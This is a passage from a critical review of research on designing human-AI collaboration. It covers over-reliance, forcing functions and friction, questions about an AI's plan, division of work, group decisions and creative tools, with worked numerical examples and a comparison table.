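Here *w* is the number of similar decisions the person will later make alone. Suppose a recommendation gives her an 85% chance of being right but teaches her nothing, while an explanation alone gives her a 70% chance and raises her later accuracy by three percentage points. The explanation is better only if she will make more than five such decisions alone. For a trainee who will make 20, the explanation is worth 0.70 + 20 × 0.03 = 1.30 right decisions, compared with 0.85 for the recommendation.

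Accuracy and learning still conflict, but the system can teach when people have time to benefit from it and give answers when they don't. It can't choose *w*, the weight on learning. A hospital that sets *w* to zero will get the most accurate decisions today, but its staff may lose skill over time. Neither objective covered time or creative quality, although a designer could add a penalty for each minute a decision takes.

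The researchers call the approach promising but claim only that the resulting policies "may" serve such objectives. A known weakness of learning from old records is that they contain only the help people actually received. If earlier designers gave explanations mainly to strong users, explanations will look more effective than they are. The records also come from one AI, and the best policy may be different for a more accurate one.

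### Friction where errors are likely

*Friction* is a small obstacle, such as an extra click or a pause, that interrupts a habit. *Modulating Language Model Experiences through Frictions* (2024) applies the idea to language models, drawing on earlier work on forcing strategies in medicine and on "microboundaries", small interruptions that make people use technology more mindfully. Selective friction appears only where the user or the model is likely to err, so the rest of the work stays fast.

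The condition for a gain in accuracy shows why this could help. Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 two-option questions. The AI is right 90% of the time on 80 of them and 40% of the time on the other 20. A pause before people can accept the AI's answer lowers over-reliance by 30 percentage points and useful reliance by 10.

| Where the pause appears | Errors avoided | Right answers lost | Net change |
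|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 disagreements | 6.0 | 8.0 | −2.0 |
| The 20 where the AI is weak | 3.6 | 0.8 | +2.8 |
| 20 chosen at random | 1.2 | 1.6 | −0.4 |

People react to the pause the same way in every row, so the whole improvement comes from knowing where the AI is weak. Pausing only on those 20 questions takes a fifth as much time as pausing on every question. A designer who knows where the AI is weak could also use selective advice instead of selective friction, by hiding the AI's answer on the same 20 questions.

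### Questions about an AI's plan

Many tools show a plan before they produce a long document. The plan lets people check whether the AI understood the request, but they can approve a plan without thinking, just as they can an answer. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether cognitive forcing functions applied to the plan would help.

They recruited 214 people online to review five pieces of AI writing, including an analysis of product reviews, a persuasive essay and a tidied set of meeting minutes. GPT-4o had produced each plan and draft in advance, so everyone saw the same texts. Three of the plans contained a deliberate mistake (a wrong step, a missing step or some irrelevant steps), which the draft repeated. After reading the plan and the draft, people rated how ready the work was to use. What they did next depended on their group:

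- 45 people chose a step in the plan and identified what it took for granted ("assumptions").
- 50 people chose the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed ("what-if").
- 59 people answered both sets of questions.
- 60 people, the control group, only clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers measured over-reliance as the share of flawed drafts that participants accepted in their feedback. The reported effect sizes allow a rough estimate of the gaps between groups if the underlying rates were between 20% and 80%.

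| Outcome | Comparison | Estimated gap | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | Assumptions against what-if | 15–19 points lower | 0.008 |
| Accurate feedback | Assumptions against what-if | 10–12 points higher | 0.04 |
| Changed readiness rating | Assumptions against control | 10–12 points higher | 0.03 |
| Overall workload | All four groups | no significant difference | 0.39 |

Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions questions reduced over-reliance most effectively without adding to workload. But no set of questions significantly reduced over-reliance compared with the control group, which is the more relevant comparison for most designers because they will be deciding whether to use questions at all.

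These tests also treat three answers from one person as if they came from three people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. The researchers ran a second analysis that allows for this, but its results are puzzling because they contradict the raw data. It reverses the ranking of the four groups, giving people with the assumptions questions much lower odds of accurate feedback than the control group (an odds ratio of 0.45, p = 0.002). It also finds that feedback was more accurate on flawed drafts, while the raw data show it was less accurate.

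One explanation is that the analysis predicted inaccurate feedback instead of accurate feedback. In that case, the assumptions questions cut the odds of a mistake by more than half. If the analysis is correct as published, the questions made mistakes more likely. Until this is resolved, the experiment is not reliable evidence that asking these questions is better than asking none.

The evidence on trust is indirect because the researchers treat a changed readiness rating as a sign that people had adjusted their trust. Trust in generative AI was similar across the groups at the start (p = 0.85). However, the second analysis found no significant differences in how often the groups changed their ratings, and a rating can also change for the worse.

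People found the assumptions questions alone less mentally demanding than both sets together (p = 0.01), but rated the combination most helpful. Helpfulness ratings are therefore a poor guide to which questions reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried three of the versions, six preferred the assumptions questions, four the what-if questions and one the plain button. One interviewee had skimmed a draft without knowing where to start, and the assumptions questions led them to a step that relied on information missing from the source material.

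Participants saw the finished draft before the questions, so the experiment can't show whether catching a bad plan early would save time. They also never revised the drafts, so it is unknown whether the questions would have improved the writing.

### When the extra step disappears

Extra steps may also change what people do when the steps are absent. Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, asked 34 employees of their company to answer eight questions about policies such as parental leave and business travel. For each question, people had a policy document and a reply suggested by an AI. Four of the eight replies were plausible but wrong.

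The researchers randomly assigned each person to one forcing function, which appeared on half of the questions. One group had to write a reply before seeing the AI's. Another saw highlights on the passages of the document that most resembled the AI's reply. A third had to read the document before seeing the rest of the task.

On the questions without the extra step, people in the write-first group used some of the AI's text in 61% of their replies, compared with 42% in the highlighting group. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people found writing first tiring and made up for it by relying on the AI when they could. One participant said that editing someone else's work is always easier than starting from scratch.

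This would be an important side effect, but the evidence for it is weak. The difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.09), and each group had only about 11 people. The effect of the extra step on AI use did vary between the groups (p = 0.008), but that could mean that writing first made people use the AI less while the step was in place, as the designers intended. The highlighting may also have made people warier of the AI on later questions. To show a rebound, an experiment would need a group that was never given a forcing function.

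Swaroop and colleagues' experiment with alien puzzles offers some support. In it, people who were not under time pressure over-relied more on the advice when it came first on only some puzzles. Both results suggest that a design can affect behaviour on cases where it is not used.

A rebound would be a particular problem for selective friction, which depends on leaving most cases alone. The harm would depend on how well the system chose which cases to leave alone. In the example of 100 disagreements, the AI is right 90% of the time where there is no pause, so following it more often there would usually help, and would do harm only where the system had failed to flag an error. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend using forcing functions only when the AI is not highly confident, which would work well only if its confidence predicts its errors well.

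None of the three forcing functions significantly reduced the harm from wrong suggestions. There was little over-reliance to reduce, because people used the AI's text in only 13% of replies (about 18) when it was wrong, compared with 92% when it was right. Replies were still worse when the suggestion was wrong (4.3 compared with 5.8 on a six-item quality score), but wrong suggestions always came with the same four questions, which may have been harder.

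The experiment revealed a kind of over-reliance that the usual measures miss. Some people pasted the AI's wrong reply in front of a correct one. One reply, for example, told an employee they could use the company credit card for a private hotel stay, then explained how to book with a personal card. These people neither accepted nor rejected the advice, and the recipient has to work out which half of the reply is true.

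### Output that is cheaper to verify

Fok and Weld argue that an explanation helps people make better decisions only if it lets them verify the AI's answer. Explanations that do this let people check just as carefully with less effort, so they could in principle both improve accuracy and save time.

In the earlier example of customer replies, an employee's check cost $1 and saved only $0.60 on average. Suppose the AI links every claim in a draft to the line of company policy that supports it. Checking a draft then takes 30 seconds instead of two minutes and still catches 60% of mistakes. Each check now costs $0.25 and still saves $0.60 on average, so she should check every draft. This takes more time than skipping the check, but only a quarter of the time a full reading used to take.

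The best evidence comes from a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people saw highlighted paths through mazes, but most real mistakes are harder to see than a path that crosses a wall.

The highlighting in the experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues is closer to everyday conditions. It used text embeddings to mark the sentences in the policy document most similar to the AI's reply. Some people said it let them find the relevant passage without reading the whole document, but another complained that it almost never marked the answer. Similarity is also a poor test of truth, because a wrong reply can borrow the document's wording without answering the question. If such a shortcut catches only 20% of mistakes in the customer replies, each check saves $0.20 but costs $0.25, so checking is no longer worthwhile. People may also feel that they have checked a reply when they haven't.

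### Dividing the work

People and AI can also take separate cases instead of both working on every one. Suppose 80 of 100 cases are routine and 20 are unusual. The AI is right on 95% of the routine cases and 60% of the unusual ones, and the person is right on 85% and 80%. The AI alone would get 88 cases right, and the person alone would get 84. If the AI takes the routine cases and the person takes the unusual ones, they get 92 right, and the person works on only a fifth of the cases.

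This design can avoid the conflict between accuracy and speed only if the cases are sorted correctly. If a share *m* of each kind of case goes to the wrong partner, the team gets 92 − 12*m* right. Once a third of the cases go to the wrong partner, the team does no better than the AI alone.

Meske, Hermanns and Brachten (2026), in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little*, cite three conditions for successful collaboration that Fügener and colleagues identified in 2022. The person and the AI must have different strengths, recognize those strengths, and follow efficient rules for handing over work. Meske and colleagues interviewed 14 people who regularly used generative AI at work. The interviewees had a good general sense of which tasks suited it, and trusted it to polish text whose content they had already checked. When it supplied facts they did not know, many felt they had to verify those facts,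 which used up some of the time they had saved.

Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz (2025), in *A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration*, propose dividing work by risk and complexity:

- On simple, low-risk tasks, the AI works alone.
- On complex, low-risk tasks such as brainstorming, people and the AI work as partners.
- On simple, high-risk tasks such as dispensing medicine, a person oversees the AI.
- On complex, high-risk tasks, a person leads and the AI criticizes her decisions.

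Keeping people involved in risky work may prevent rare but disastrous errors, even if the AI is better on average. But how risky a task is doesn't determine whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right, so a person who is worse than the AI at a dangerous task can make it more dangerous by overruling the AI.

Afroogh and colleagues also cite Dai and Singh (2023), who studied medical care and favoured using AI to screen low-risk patients before they see a specialist and to give a second opinion on high-risk patients afterwards. For patients in between, the best policy was sometimes to use no AI. This is hard to reconcile with Afroogh and colleagues' claim that leaving AI out completely is never justified.

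They propose this framework but have not tested it. Only three experiments in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues divided the work in advance, so there is little direct evidence for any version of the idea. A fixed division could also weaken people's skills. Someone who never handles routine cases loses practice on them and is less likely to notice if the AI starts getting them wrong.

### Groups deciding with an AI

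Most experiments pair one person with one AI, but groups make many important decisions. Natali, Marconi and colleagues gave 46 master's students 19 logic puzzles with advice from a simulated AI (*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop*). The AI was right on the first nine puzzles, to build trust, and wrong on six of the last ten.

Each puzzle took three minutes. Everyone first spent a minute answering alone. In some groups of four, members then saw the AI's advice and had two minutes to discuss it ("AI first"). In others, they discussed the puzzle for a minute, gave a group answer, and then had a minute to reconsider with the AI's advice ("discussion first"). The remaining students worked individually with the AI. In the table, the groups' starting accuracy combines members' individual answers, giving more weight to confident ones.

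| | Accuracy before advice or discussion | Final accuracy | Person-minutes per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | – | 68% | 0 |
| Individuals with AI | – | 69% | 3 |
| Groups, AI first | 58% | 79% | 12 |
| Groups, discussion first | 50% | 75% | 12 |

None of the teams did significantly better than the AI alone. The paper reports six groups, although the sizes of its statistical tests imply seven. Either number is too small to decide which order is better. The AI-first groups also started out more accurate and had twice as long to consider the advice.

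Groups were less likely than individuals to abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one. Groups that discussed the puzzle before seeing the AI's advice relied on it least, but they also rejected more of its correct advice. Natali and colleagues suspect that early discussion made members commit to a shared answer. Such a discussion is a cognitive forcing function for a group, and it seems to involve the same trade-off.

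In the discussion-first groups studied by Natali and colleagues, discussion raised accuracy from 50% to 58%, and the final minute with the AI's advice raised it to 75%. Some of that second gain may come from the extra minute of discussion, but there is no sign that talking helped more than the AI did. These figures are evidence against the team's conclusion that discussion with peers is the most powerful way to improve people's performance.

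Groups also take more of people's time. On 100 puzzles, an AI-first group would get about 10 more right than an individual with AI, but would take 15 more person-hours, or about 90 minutes for each extra right answer. That may be worthwhile for a surgical decision but not for a customer's refund.

Both individuals and group members trusted the AI more at the end than at the start, even though it had just got most of the last ten puzzles wrong. Group members reported significantly more trust than individuals, although they relied on it less when it was wrong.

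AI may also make groups less useful. Meske and colleagues cite Fügener and colleagues (2021), who found that AI advice made individuals more accurate but reduced the knowledge that only people contributed. Small groups benefited from AI, but larger ones could do worse. If everyone consults the same AI before a meeting, the group has fewer independent opinions to combine. Having members write down their own answers first, as in the experiment by Natali and colleagues, would preserve some independence.

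### Friction in creative tools

In creative work, the purpose of friction is more to keep people thinking for themselves than to catch errors. *Human-AI Co-Creativity* (Singla, Ravichander and colleagues, 2026) surveys ideas from a workshop at a machine-learning conference. One speaker, Hwajung Hong, proposed having the AI act as a naive student whom the designer has to teach. A product designer who asks an ordinary chatbot for a chair gets a finished sketch. If the AI instead asks why the chair needs four legs, the designer has to explain a choice she might have made out of habit. Hong also suggested having designers use their own judgement to direct several specialized AI agents, instead of handing over the task.

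Singla and colleagues report no measured effects for these ideas. Using them would obviously take time, and a benefit is plausible given Jo and Raghavan's earlier results on editing and Luan, Kim and Zhou's on guided exchange of ideas. But an AI student that asks every designer about the chair's legs could lead them all to design similar chairs without legs.

Changing what the AI suggests can also protect diversity. Suppose 100 writers ask an AI for a plot, and it gives them all the one that readers rate highest, at 8 out of 10. If it instead picks at random from 20 plots with an average rating of 7.5, each writer shares a plot with about 5 others instead of 99. The average rating drops by half a point, and the writers work just as fast. Another speaker, John Joon Young Chung, described training language models to learn more from rare, high-quality examples so that their output varies more.

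This avoids the effort that makes friction unpopular, and it works even for writers who copy the first suggestion. However, Singla and colleagues point out that researchers usually test such methods on the AI alone, and it is unclear whether the benefits carry over when people work with it. For example, writers might all reject the unusual plots and ask again until they get a familiar one.

### The designs compared

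The table includes results from earlier experiments on the same design. A dash means that none of the results above cover that outcome.

| Design | Accuracy | Over-reliance | Time | Creative output | User acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective advice | Better than fixed advice | – | – | – | More positive response to advice |
| Assumptions questions about a plan | Unclear compared with no questions | No significant fall compared with no questions | – | – | 6 of 12 interviewees preferred them |
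| Own answer before the AI's | No significant gain | Lower on puzzles under time pressure | 14 seconds slower per puzzle under time pressure | – | Some users disliked the extra work |
| Highlighted maze paths | Higher on large mazes | Lower on large mazes | – | – | People gave up pay for them |
| Highlighted document passages | No significant gain | No significant fall | – | – | Mixed |
| Division by risk and complexity | – | – | – | – | – |
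| Groups of four with AI | 75–79%, compared with 69% for individuals | Lower than for individuals | Four times the labour | – | Trust in AI rose |
| Guided exchange of ideas | – | – | – | More creative over repeated rounds, variety between people untested | – |
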